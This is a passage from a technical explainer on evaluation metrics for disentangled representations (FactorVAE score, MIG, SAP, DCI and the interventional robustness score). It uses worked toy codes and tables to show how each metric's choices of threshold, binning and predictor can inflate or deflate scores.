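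Zeros on a leaderboard can be unreliable. One entry in a disentanglement competition on AIcrowd has a headline FactorVAE score of 0.000, but its detailed results list 0.614.

The score also jumps to $1/K$ when a single latent survives instead of none. That latent has the smallest ratio in every batch, so the majority vote is always for the same factor, whether the latent is pure noise or a perfect copy of a factor. If code C's first latent were $g_1$ at full strength, the code would score 0.25, the same as guessing.

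All of this applies to the mean code. In the sampled code, the encoder's noise gives a collapsed latent a variance of about 1, so the threshold never removes it, and codes C and D would score about 0.25.

### How the threshold can mislead

The threshold either keeps a latent or drops it entirely, so a small change in scale can move a code's score from the bottom of the range to the top. One example is a scaled-down copy of code A, with $z_j = a\,g_j$ for all four latents and an encoder variance of 1. Identifying all four factors takes 9.2 nats.

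| Scale $a$ | Variance of each mean | KL term, all latents (nats) | Score, cut at variance 0.05 | Score, cut at standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is worrying because the score is perfect under either reading of the rule, even though the sampled code holds at most 0.13 of the 9.2 nats. The threshold catches a code that has collapsed almost entirely, but one that has lost 98% of the information can still pass.

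The opposite error affects encoders whose outputs are small. An encoder that outputs $z_j = 0.25\,g_j$ with negligible noise is as good as code A in every respect, but each latent has a variance of 0.025, so its score under the paper's rule is 0. Doubling the whole code raises the score to 1. VAEs rarely have this problem because the KL term favours latents with a total variance near 1, and an informative latent has little noise, so most of that variance is in the mean. Researchers now also use the score on other kinds of encoder, which have no such pressure.

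Rescaling every latent to unit variance before the test would not help, because it would also magnify the collapsed latents. In a VAE, the encoder's output variance distinguishes the two cases, since it is close to 1 for the faint copies in the table and close to 0 for the small but precise encoder. Bonheme and Grzes use this variance to sort latents into active and passive, which is closer to what Kim and Mnih originally described.

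### Mixed, split and coarse codes that score 1

The vote uses only *which* latent has the smallest ratio and ignores how small that ratio is. Sepliarskaia and colleagues exploited this with three independent, normally distributed factors and a code that mixes all of them into every latent:

$$z_1 = 0.5g_1 + 0.4g_2 + 0.5g_3,\quad z_2 = 0.4g_1 + 0.5g_2 + 0.5g_3,\quad z_3 = 0.4g_1 + 0.4g_2 + 0.6g_3.$$

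Using batches of 128, they got a FactorVAE score of 1. The reason is visible in the expected ratios:

| Fixed factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | **0.62** | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| $g_2$ | 0.76 | **0.62** | 0.76 |
| $g_3$ | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.47** |

Each factor has a different winning latent, so the votes are always right, even though that latent keeps about half or more of its usual variance when the factor is fixed. A user who wanted to change only $g_1$ would have to adjust all three latents.

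Code B avoids a high score only because its mixing is perfectly even. If its first pair becomes $g_1 + 0.9g_2$ and $0.9g_1 - g_2$, and the second pair changes likewise, the ratios of the first two latents are 0.45 and 0.55 with $g_1$ fixed, and their order reverses with $g_2$ fixed. The score rises from 0.5 to almost 1, although the code is nearly as mixed as before.

The score also does not penalize spreading one factor over several latents. If a code has eight latents and stores each of the four factors twice, fixing $g_1$ reduces the variance of two latents to zero. The metric may pick either as the lowest-variance latent, but both encode $g_1$, so the score is 1. A code that stores an angle as its sine and cosine scores 1 for the same reason. Sepliarskaia and colleagues classify the FactorVAE score as a measure of modularity, meaning whether each latent responds to only one factor, and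 a duplicated factor does not violate that. Duplication is a fault only for users who also need compactness, which they have to measure separately.

They do object to how the score treats missing factors. A code with one clean latent for each of three factors and none for the others is modular, but it scores only $3/K$. This is one of the score's better features for detecting collapse, because it gives at least a rough count of the factors the code has kept.

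The FactorVAE score does not measure how much information the latents keep about each factor. If a latent records only which half of its range a robot joint is in, the metric still selects it every time that joint is fixed, just as it would select a latent that records all 40 positions.

### Batch size and dependent factors

Kim and Mnih computed the score with 100 images per batch and 800 votes, while *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used 200 images per batch, with 800 votes for training and 800 for testing. When Kim and Mnih varied these settings on one β-VAE, the FactorVAE score changed much less than the beta-VAE score did.

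Batch size makes little difference for a code like A, where the winning ratio is exactly 0. It matters more when latents depend only weakly on their factors, because a variance estimated from 64 images is off by around 18% if the latent is roughly normal. Suppose there are four latents, and a quarter of each one's variance comes from its own factor and the rest from noise that varies from image to image. Fixing the factor lowers the expected ratio from 1 to 0.75, and one of the other three latents often falls below that by chance. This code would score roughly 0.7 with batches of 64, 0.8 with batches of 100 and 0.95 with batches of 200. Chen and colleagues objected to both the beta-VAE and the FactorVAE score partly because choices like batch size affect the result.

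Both scores also need images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary freely. Kim and Mnih point out that a data set may not contain every combination of factor values, and that their score is unsuitable when the factors depend on one another. If large objects were always red, fixing the size at large would also fix the colour, and the latents for both would stay still. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Relevance Factor VAE*, reverse the test by changing one factor while the others stay fixed, and report better agreement with visual inspection. Their version still requires separate control over each factor.

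## MIG, SAP and DCI: scores computed from a factor-by-latent table

MIG, SAP and DCI need only a random sample of images with known factor values, whereas the FactorVAE score needs specially chosen batches. Each score is computed in two steps. The first fills in a table with one row per factor and one column per latent, where each entry measures how strongly that latent relates to that factor. The second reduces the table to one number. Locatello and colleagues also combined steps from different metrics, for example by filling in the table with MIG's method and reducing it with DCI's formula.

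This is the table for code B, whose latents are sums and differences of pairs of factors. The entries are mutual information, the measure MIG uses, in nats.

| | $z_1 = g_1+g_2$ | $z_2 = g_1-g_2$ | $z_3 = g_3+g_4$ | $z_4 = g_3-g_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| $g_2$ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| $g_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| $g_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The sum $g_1+g_2$ has 19 possible values, with the middle ones more likely, and its entropy is 2.79 nats. Once $g_1$ is known, the sum has ten equally likely values, one for each value of $g_2$, and its entropy falls to 2.30 nats. The difference, 0.49 nats, is the mutual information between $z_1$ and $g_1$. Together $z_1$ and $z_2$ determine $g_1$ completely, but the table doesn't show this because each entry covers a single latent.

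MIG and SAP compare entries within a row of the table, so they measure compactness, or how few latents share a factor. DCI disentanglement compares entries within a column, so it measures modularity, or how few factors share a latent.

### MIG: the gap in mutual information

Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap together with β-TCVAE. For each factor, it takes the latent with the most information about the factor, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy:

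$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(z_{(1)};g_k) - I(z_{(2)};g_k)}{H(g_k)}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the latents with the highest and second-highest mutual information with factor $k$. This mutual information cannot exceed the factor's entropy, so every term lies between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues considered averaging only the best entries, but they wanted the score to penalize two faults that this average would miss. One is a mixed code like B, where each latent contains a fair amount of information about several factors. The average of the best entries would be 0.49/2.30 ≈ 0.21 for code B, while the gap is 0. The other is duplication, where more than one latent encodes a factor even though one already encodes it reliably.

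Papers fill in the table in two ways. The original method uses the sampled code. It draws 10,000 samples for each value of a factor and computes the information from the densities that the encoder outputs. Locatello and colleagues use the mean code instead, to match the other scores. They encode 10,000 images, sort each latent's means into 20 bins, and count how often each bin $b$ occurs together with each factor value $v$:

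$$I = \sum_{v,b} P(v,b)\,\ln\frac{P(v,b)}{P(v)\,P(b)}.$$

With this second method the four codes score as follows.

- **Code A**: $z_1$ identifies $g_1$ exactly, which gives 2.30 nats, and the other latents hold nothing about it. The gap is 2.30/2.30 = 1 for every factor, and MIG is 1.
- **Code B**: the two best entries in each row are equal, so MIG is 0.
- **Code C**: if the 20 bins span each latent's own range, the factor of 0.01 has no effect, and $z_1$ has a gap of 1 for $g_1$. The other three factors have a gap of 0. MIG is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25.
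- **Code D**: all entries are close to 0. With 10,000 images the estimates come out slightly positive by chance, around 0.009 nats, but the chance amounts are similar for all four latents. MIG is below 0.001.

The original method uses the sampled code and gives code C a very different MIG, about 0.000002, because the sampled code holds at most 0.00002 nats about $g_1$. The two versions also differ in less extreme cases. Suppose $z_j = g_j$ for all four latents and the encoder variance is 1. The mean code has a MIG of 1, but the sampled code has a MIG of about 0.07, because the noise leaves only 0.17 of the 2.30 nats. When a paper reports MIG for a collapsed model, the most important detail to include is whether it used the mean or the sampled code.

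### SAP: the gap in predictability

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, proposed the separated attribute predictability (SAP) score because the beta-VAE score didn't match what they saw in decoded images. On dSprites, one variant of their DIP-VAE had a beta-VAE score of 98.7%, against 95.7% for a β-VAE with β = 60. But when they changed one latent at a time and looked at the decoded images, the β-VAE separated the factors better. The SAP scores matched this, with 0.55 for the β-VAE and 0.19 for the DIP-VAE. However, the β-VAE's reconstruction error was about six times as high, and its images were hazy blobs, so a model can have a high SAP score even when its code has lost a good deal of information.

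The entries of the SAP table measure how well one latent alone predicts one factor. For a continuous factor, the entry $S_{kj}$ is the R² of a straight-line fit, which equals the squared correlation between latent and factor. For a discrete factor, Kumar and colleagues place one or more thresholds on the latent and use the balanced accuracy, meaning the accuracy averaged over the factor's values. The score is the mean gap between the two best latents for each factor:

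$$\text{SAP} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(S_{k(1)} - S_{k(2)}\big).$$

They also set all entries of an inactive latent to 0. A latent is inactive if the variance of its mean is close to 0, but they give no threshold.

With R², code A scores 1. In code B, $g_1$ accounts for half the variance of $z_1$ and half the variance of $z_2$. Both entries are 0.5, so the gap and SAP are both 0. In code D all the correlations are tiny, and SAP is about 0.

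The SAP score of code C depends on how the predictor handles $z_1$, which has a variance of 0.00004. R² does not depend on a latent's scale, so $z_1$ still predicts $g_1$ perfectly. The gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and SAP is 0.25. But if a researcher counts $z_1$ as inactive, which seems right for such a small variance, all entries are 0 and so is SAP.

Locatello and colleagues use a linear support vector machine with the setting C = 0.01. This classifier is sensitive to scale because it has to pay for large weights. In its standard form, training minimises

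$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + C \sum_{\text{images}} \text{loss},$$

where $w$ is the weight on the latent. Consider the task of separating one value of $g_1$ from the other nine, using 10,000 images. A classifier with $w = 0$ that always outputs −1, for "other", has an average loss of 0.2, so the whole expression equals 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.2 = 20. The best classifier cannot do worse, so $\tfrac12 w^2$ is at most 20 and $w$ is at most about 6.3. With $z_1$ between −0.01 and 0.01, the latent can then move the output by no more than 0.063 in either direction, although the two classes have targets of −1 and +1. The classifier ignores most of what $z_1$ contains, and SAP is close to 0.

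Accuracy, unlike R², is also not 0 for a latent unrelated to the factor. Guessing a ten-valued factor is right 10% of the time, so code A scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 with thresholds and balanced accuracy. For a factor with two values, such as object size in MPI3D, the largest possible gap between two active latents is 0.5. Setting the entries of inactive latents to 0 creates gaps even for factors the code has lost. If only $z_1$ counts as active in code C, each lost factor has a gap of 0.1, the difference between chance accuracy for $z_1$ and the 0 entered for the other three latents. SAP is then (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 ≈ 0.33, which is higher than with R².

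| Predictor | Code A | Code C |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 | 0.25 |
| Thresholds and balanced accuracy | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Linear support vector machine, C = 0.01 | at most 0.9 | close to 0 |
| R² or thresholds, with $z_1$ of code C counted as inactive | 1 or 0.9 | 0 |

Researchers call several of these versions SAP. *Disentangling Hippocampal Shape Variations* (2024) computes it with R², while *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses balanced accuracy for discrete factors and R² for continuous ones. A difference of 0.1 between SAP scores from two papers may therefore be due entirely to how each paper computed the score.

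### DCI: importance weights and entropy

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) splits DCI into three scores so that each measures a separate property. The method starts with a predictor for each factor that uses all the latents. The table entry $R_{kj}$ is the importance of latent $j$ in the predictor for factor $k$.

Eastwood and Williams tried two kinds of predictor, lasso and random forests. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to set weak weights to exactly 0. They scale every latent and factor to unit variance, then use the absolute weight as the importance. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which predicts a factor through a series of yes-or-no splits on single latents. The importance of a latent is its share of all the splits. Locatello and colleagues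 instead use gradient boosted trees, which are built one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

*Disentanglement* works down the columns. Dividing a column by its sum gives shares $P_{kj}$ that add up to 1, and the score of latent $j$ is one minus the entropy of these shares:

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{kj}\log_K P_{kj}, \qquad D = \sum_j \rho_j D_j.$$

The logarithm has base $K$, so $D_j$ is 1 for a latent that matters for a single factor and 0 for one that matters equally for all. The weight $\rho_j$ is the latent's share of the table's total importance. An unused latent gets a weight near 0, so having more latents than factors need not lower the score.

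*Completeness* applies the same formula along the rows, with the number of latents as the logarithm base, and averages over the factors. It is 1 when each factor depends on a single latent. *Informativeness* is the prediction error on new images. Eastwood and Williams divide this error by the factor's standard deviation, so a perfect predictor scores 0 and one that always predicts the factor's average scores 1.

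Other papers convert informativeness into a score where higher is better, which can be misleading. Carbonneau and colleagues use 1 − 6 × (mean squared error) for factors scaled to run from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference between two independent, uniformly distributed values is 1/6, so random guesses score 0. But a predictor that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1/12, so it scores 0.5 without using any information about the input.

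For code A each factor depends on its own latent, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1 and the error is 0. In code B, $g_1$ is half the sum of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so both latents get the same weight, about 0.71 after scaling. The same goes for $g_2$. The shares in the column of $z_1$ are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and

$$D_1 = 1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5.$$

All four latents have a disentanglement score of 0.5, so the code does too. Completeness is also 0.5, because each factor depends equally on two of the four latents. A linear predictor recovers the factors with zero error. The DCI scores thus show both that code B mixes its factors in pairs and that it keeps all the information about them, while MIG and SAP are simply 0.

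Code C can score anything from 0 to 1. Lasso's scaling removes the factor of 0.01, so $z_1$ predicts $g_1$ with a weight of about 1. Nothing predicts the other three factors. If Lasso sets their weights to 0, the column of $z_1$ is (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives $D_1 = 1$. The other three latents have no importance, so they don't affect the average, and code C gets a perfect disentanglement score. Without any penalty, chance weights of about 0.01 would remain, and the score would still be about 0.9.

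Trees give the opposite result because their importances are normalized to sum to 1. In a finite sample, some splits always reduce the error for $g_2$ slightly. Since $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_4$ are constant, every split is on $z_1$, which gets 100% of the importance for a factor it cannot predict. The same happens for $g_3$ and $g_4$, so the column of $z_1$ becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and disentanglement is 0. Completeness is 1 because each factor appears to depend on only one latent.

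In a real collapsed VAE, the means of the other latents are slightly noisy rather than exactly zero, so the trees spread their chance splits over all four latents.

| How the table is filled for code C | Column of $z_1$ | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso weights | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Tree shares, other latents constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Tree shares, other latents faint noise | 1, then between 0 and ¼ each | about 0.2 to 0.4 |

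Code D scores about 0 with trees because its four latents are equally useless, so each gets about a quarter of the splits for every factor. Lasso is less reliable. When Carbonneau and colleagues applied Lasso to eight factors and eight latents of pure noise, disentanglement and completeness were both above 0.3. The penalty removes most weights but leaves a few by chance, and the entropy depends only on their proportions. A column of 0.012, 0.003, 0 and 0 scores 0.64, the same as a column with weights a hundred times larger. If Lasso removes every weight, the shares are 0/0 and the score is undefined.

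### Averages over factors and averages over latents

These are the scores of the four codes, computed on the mean code.

| Code | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | DCI prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, mixed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, faint trace | 0.25 | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| D, faint noise | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 with trees | 1 |

MIG and SAP average over factors, giving each a weight of $1/K$ whether or not the code contains it, so a lost factor usually adds a zero to the sum and lowers the score. DCI disentanglement averages over latents, weighted by how much the predictors use them, so a lost factor has no fixed weight. If the importances are raw weights, the lost factor adds nothing to any column, and the remaining latents look as disentangled as before. If the importances are shares, the lost factor's row still sums to 1. Its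 values come from chance splits spread over the surviving latents, which makes those latents look entangled.

Removing latents from code A one at a time, by setting them to a constant, shows the size of the effect.

| Factors kept | MIG, and SAP with R² | DCI disentanglement, raw weights | DCI disentanglement, shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
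| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The trees for the lost factor divide their splits evenly among the three remaining latents, a third each. Each of these latents then has a column with a 1 for its own factor and ⅓ for the lost one. As shares these are ¾ and ¼, and one minus their entropy gives the 0.59. The score drops because the predictor fits noise. Eastwood and Williams' procedure tunes the forest's depth on separate validation images, so the forest might make few splits on noise or none. If the trees for the lost factor make no splits, its row is empty, as with raw weights.

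A DCI disentanglement score of 1 is correct here, because losing a factor does not make a code less modular. The score is misleading when a paper reports it as the quality of the whole code. Eastwood and Williams, who introduced it, report it alongside completeness and informativeness. Completeness averages over factors, but it does not reliably reveal a lost factor either, as its value of 1 for code C shows.

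The difference between rows and columns also appears in trained models. Locatello and colleagues applied each reduction formula to the same table. The MIG, SAP and completeness formulas always agreed closely on which models were better, while DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. The researchers concluded that MIG and SAP measure completeness, and that a high score on either does not rule out a latent that holds several factors.

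### How the entries depend on bins and predictors

A model's score can change when only the method of filling in the table changes. Suppose each latent of code A is the cube of its factor, $z_j = g_j^3$. Each latent still identifies its factor exactly and depends on no other factor. But cubing moves the middle values closer together. The values ±0.33 and ±0.11 become ±0.037 and ±0.001, and with 20 equal bins between −1 and 1, 0.037 and 0.001 fall in the same bin, so MIG falls to 0.88. A straight line no longer fits perfectly, so SAP falls to 0.85. DCI disentanglement with trees stays at 1, because a tree can place its splits anywhere.

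Carbonneau and colleagues tested the same effect by making the relation between factors and latents in a perfect code increasingly nonlinear. Scores that use equal-width bins fell because most samples ended up in the middle bins. Scores that use a linear fit to measure how well a factor can be recovered fell too. Noise also lowers MIG because it pushes samples into neighbouring bins.

The number of bins also affects the gap. Each joint of the robot arm in MPI3D has 40 positions, and a latent sorted into 20 bins can hold at most ln 20 ≈ 3.0 of the factor's ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats. A perfect latent then has a gap of 0.81, unless the researcher also sorts the factor into 20 bins. Using more bins requires more images. For an unrelated latent and a ten-valued factor, chance alone adds about $9 \times (\text{bins} - 1)/(2N)$ nats to the estimated mutual information for $N$ images. With 20 bins, that is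 about 0.009 nats for 10,000 images and roughly 0.9 nats for 100.

It is uncertain whether binning and sampling give similar results on real models. In *Low MIG and AAM metrics* (2019), a GitHub thread about an open-source VAE library, one user found that the binned estimate was consistently lower than the sampling-based one on the same models, and that changing the number of bins made little difference. The user also got a very low MIG on dSprites after shuffling the images, because the original program assumes the images are in the data set's own order and works out the factor values from their positions. This is an informal report, but the shuffling error is easy to make, and the low score can be mistaken for a sign of a bad model.

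Chen and colleagues point out that MIG is also limited when different values of a factor produce the same image. A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so 40 evenly spaced orientations give only 10 distinct images. An encoder can therefore recover at most ln 10 of the ln 40 nats, which limits the gap to ln 10 / ln 40 ≈ 0.62.

For DCI, the choice of predictor can reverse the ranking of the models. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five factors: the horizontal angle of view (azimuth), elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. They compared ten-number codes from four models: principal components analysis (PCA), a linear method; a VAE; a β-VAE with β = 6; and InfoGAN, a generative network that learns to keep its code recoverable from the image.

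| Code | Disentanglement, Lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, Lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN has the lowest error with Lasso, but both VAEs have lower errors than InfoGAN with the random forest. The VAEs contain more information about the factors, in a nonlinear form that a linear predictor cannot use. The Lasso error is therefore more relevant to someone who plans to use a linear model afterwards, and the forest error to someone who wants to know whether the information is there at all.

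Lasso is also very sensitive to slight mixing. Rotating each pair of latents in code A by an angle φ gives $z_1 = \cos\varphi\, g_1 + \sin\varphi\, g_2$ and $z_2 = \cos\varphi\, g_2 - \sin\varphi\, g_1$. At 45 degrees this is code B apart from scale and sign.

| Rotation φ | SAP with R² | DCI disentanglement, Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 22.5° | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.50 |

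At 10 degrees the second factor accounts for only 3% of a latent's variance, so SAP hardly changes. But DCI uses the Lasso weights, $\cos\varphi$ and $\sin\varphi$, which are 0.98 and 0.17, so the column is already noticeably mixed. Squaring the weights before computing the entropy would raise the DCI value at 10 degrees from 0.70 to 0.90. The order of sensitivity changes when the mixing goes beyond pairs. MIG and SAP are 0 both for code B and for a code that spreads every factor evenly over all four latents, while DCI disentanglement is 0.5 for code B and 0 for the evenly spread code.

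Sometimes no model can undo a rotation, as with the earlier pair of normally distributed latents and their scaled sum and difference. Eastwood and Williams still consider informativeness valid in that case, but not disentanglement or completeness.

Trees can fit curved relationships and handle both discrete and continuous factors. For these reasons, Carbonneau and colleagues rate DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, although it was by far the slowest score they tested and needs careful tuning. If the forest fits noise in its training images, informativeness looks too high, and disentanglement and completeness look too low. SAP has a related fault. Locatello and colleagues found that its support vector machine left a long tail of small entries in the table, which they suspect come from chance correlations and from fitting a separate threshold for every latent.

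### Packed latents, copies and angles

MIG works only along rows, so it can give the maximum score even when one latent holds two factors. For the earlier MPI3D latent, $z_1$ = 2 × colour + size, both factors have a gap of 1 if no other latent holds either of them. SAP with R² gives 0.98 for colour but only 0.02 for size, since size barely affects the value of $z_1$. In DCI with tree shares, $z_1$ has two equal entries among the seven factors, so its score is $1 - \log_7 2 = 0.64$. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a high SAP does not exclude a shared latent, but they expect this mostly when the factors themselves are correlated.

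Duplicate latents have the reverse effect. Carbonneau and colleagues built codes with eight latents, in which either two or four identical latents encoded each factor. MIG and SAP were 0 in both cases because they use only the gap between the two best latents, which are identical here. A code with one spare copy of each factor therefore scores the same as pure noise. Completeness with a forest was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four, close to the formula's values for an even split, 0.67 and 0.33. With Lasso it was 1 in both cases. One copy is enough for the prediction, so Lasso gives the rest a weight of 0 and the duplication doesn't appear in the table. For SAP, Kumar and colleagues suggest first grouping strongly correlated latents and then computing the gap between groups.

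MIG is 0 for an angle stored as its sine and cosine, although many users would prefer this encoding. Each latent narrows the angle down to two mirror-image positions, so both hold the same amount of information about it. In tests by Carbonneau and colleagues, DCI with a random forest gave this encoding 1 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness. DCI with lasso, which cannot combine a sine and a cosine into an angle, gave 0.8 for disentanglement and 1 for completeness.

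Trained models do encode angles in this way. In the teapot images, several latents of Eastwood and Williams' models resembled sines and cosines of the azimuth. With a random forest, the β-VAE's completeness was at least 0.90 for each of the three colours but 0.28 for the azimuth, about what an even split over five latents would give. Eastwood and Williams argue that a model with a bell-shaped prior on each latent cannot be expected to store a circular quantity in one number. If so, the azimuth's low completeness is partly due to its being circular, and comparisons of average completeness between data sets depend on how many of their factors are angles.

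SAP also depends on an arbitrary choice, such as where an angle is measured from. Suppose an angle θ is spread evenly over the full circle, measured from 0 to 2π, and encoded by two latents, sin θ and cos θ. The squared correlation of θ with sin θ is 6/π² ≈ 0.61 and with cos θ is 0, so the SAP gap is 0.61. Carbonneau and colleagues measured 0.6. If the angle is instead measured from a starting line 45 degrees further round, with the images and the code unchanged, both latents have a squared correlation of 0.30 with the relabelled angle, and the gap is 0.

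## IRS: the interventional robustness score

Mutual information, correlation and tree importances all describe how a latent relates to a factor across the whole data set, so large but rare disturbances barely change them. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović et al., 2019) proposed the interventional robustness score (IRS), which is highly sensitive to such disturbances. If a latent tracks one factor, it should stay constant while that factor is fixed, even if the other factors change. IRS measures how far the latent moves in the worst case.

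Their example is a robot that learns several tasks from camera images. To grasp an object, the robot needs its shape and position, but not its colour. To point at all the red objects, it needs colour and position. An efficient robot would learn one general code and, for each task, build a small model on the few latents that matter. But if the latent for shape also changes with colour, the grasping model may fail on an object in an unusual colour. Colour is then a *nuisance factor*, one that the task doesn't need but that can still disturb the latents it uses.

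### Interventions and confounding

An intervention sets one factor to a chosen value and leaves the other factors alone. Painting a blue cube red is an intervention on colour. Picking the red objects out of a collection is different, because the red objects may have other things in common. In the robot example, the 3D printer that makes the objects can print certain shapes only in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated in the data although neither causes the other. A common influence like the printer is called a *confounder*.

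Suppose the printer has made 45 red cubes, 5 blue cubes, 5 red spheres and 45 blue spheres, and a latent is 1 for cubes and 0 for spheres. The latent's average is 0.9 over the red objects and 0.1 over the blue ones. Repainting an object would not change the latent, although these averages make it seem to depend on colour.

Suter and colleagues correct for this by giving each image a weight,

$$w = \frac{p(\text{the factors left free})}{N\,p(\text{all factors})},$$

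where $N$ is the number of images and the probabilities are frequencies in the data. With colour set to red, shape is the factor left free. Half the objects are cubes and 45% are red cubes, so each red cube gets a weight of 0.5/(100 × 0.45) = 1/90. Each red sphere gets 0.5/(100 × 0.05) = 1/10. The 45 red cubes and the 5 red spheres now count equally, and the latent's average is 0.5. The blue objects give 0.5 as well, so the apparent effect of colour is gone.

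The correction works without any knowledge of the confounder, but it requires that the factors do not cause one another. Suter and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a disentangled process, which allows factors to be statistically dependent as long as changing one does not change another. The data must also contain every combination of factor values at least occasionally, because if the printer never makes a blue cube, no weight can replace the missing images.

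In dSprites and similar benchmarks, every combination of factor values occurs exactly once. The factors are therefore independent, all the weights are equal, and selecting the images with a given factor value has the same effect as intervening to set that factor.

### Building the score

The score uses the mean code, so $z_j$ is the encoder's mean for one latent. $g_i$ is one factor that this latent is supposed to track.

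1. Set $g_i$ to a value $a$ and average $z_j$ over all settings of the other factors. Call this average $\bar z_j(a)$.
2. Keep $g_i = a$, set all the other factors to one particular combination $b$, and measure how far the latent is from that average. This distance, $|\bar z_j(a) - z_j(a,b)|$, is the *post-interventional disagreement*.
3. Find the largest disagreement over all combinations $b$.
4. Average these maxima over the values $a$, weighted by how often each value occurs.
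5. Divide by $M_j$, the largest distance between $z_j$ and its overall average when every factor is free to vary.
6. Subtract the result from 1.

In one formula,

$$\mathrm{IRS}_{ji} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\max_b\,|\bar z_j(a) - z_j(a,b)|\big]}{M_j}.$$

The score is 1 if no change in the other factors moves the latent, and 0 if fixing $g_i$ does not reduce how far the latent moves. Suter and colleagues compare the score to R², with worst-case deviations in place of variance. The score takes the worst case over the nuisance factors but averages over the values of the tracked factor, so a latent that is unreliable for one of ten values loses a tenth as much as it would if it were unreliable for all ten.

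This gives a table with one entry per latent and factor, which two more steps reduce to a single number. Each latent keeps its best entry, $D_j = \max_i \mathrm{IRS}_{ji}$, and the factor that gives this entry counts as the one the latent captures. The overall score is an average of these values weighted by the latents' largest deviations:

$$\mathrm{IRS} = \frac{\sum_j M_j D_j}{\sum_j M_j}.$$

The general definition allows groups of latents and groups of factors, so a user can test the sine and cosine of an angle together as one feature. The user can also choose which factors change. For a robot that works with cameras at different heights, the tracked factors would be everything except camera height, and the score would reflect how far the chosen latents shift when that height changes. Suter and colleagues suggest picking the latents that predict best among those above a set robustness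 threshold.

### Scores for separate and mixed codes

In code A, $z_1$ equals $g_1$. When $g_1$ is fixed, changing the other factors doesn't change $z_1$, so every disagreement is 0 and the entry is 1. The same is true of the other three latents, so code A has an IRS of 1.

In code B, $z_1 = g_1 + g_2$. With $g_1$ fixed at 0.33, the average of $z_1$ is 0.33, and setting $g_2$ to 1 or −1 changes that average to 1.33 or −0.67. The largest disagreement is therefore 1, as it is for the other nine values of $g_1$. With all factors free, $z_1$ can reach 2, so $M_1 = 2$ and the entry is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Fixing $g_2$ also gives 0.5. Fixing $g_3$ or $g_4$ gives 0, since $z_1$ can still reach 2. All four latents have a best entry of 0.5 and the same weight, so code B scores 0.5.

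The same calculation works for any weighted sum of the factors. If $z = \sum_k w_k g_k$ and every factor runs from −1 to 1, the latent can move by $\sum_k |w_k|$ in total. Fixing $g_i$ removes $|w_i|$ of this, which leaves

$$\mathrm{IRS}_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A latent that sums all $K$ factors with equal weight therefore scores $1/K$. With four factors it scores 0.25, even though it mixes them as evenly as possible and its DCI disentanglement is 0. The lowest possible IRS of a mixed code depends on the number of factors and on how the latent combines them. For example, a latent that is 1 when $g_1$ and $g_2$ have the same sign and −1 otherwise scores 0, because it can still take both values when either factor alone is fixed.

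The next table compares IRS with the largest squared correlation between the latent and any one factor. In the row with the rare jump, the latent equals $g_1$ except that it rises by 1 when $g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$ are all at their highest value, which happens in one image out of 1,000.

| Latent | Largest R² | IRS |
|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $g_1$ with a rare jump | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| $g_1$ and $g_2$ mixed by a 10° rotation | 0.97 | 0.85 |
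| $g_1 + 0.3\,(g_2+g_3+g_4)$ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| $g_1+g_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 × colour + size (MPI3D) | 0.98 | 0.91 |

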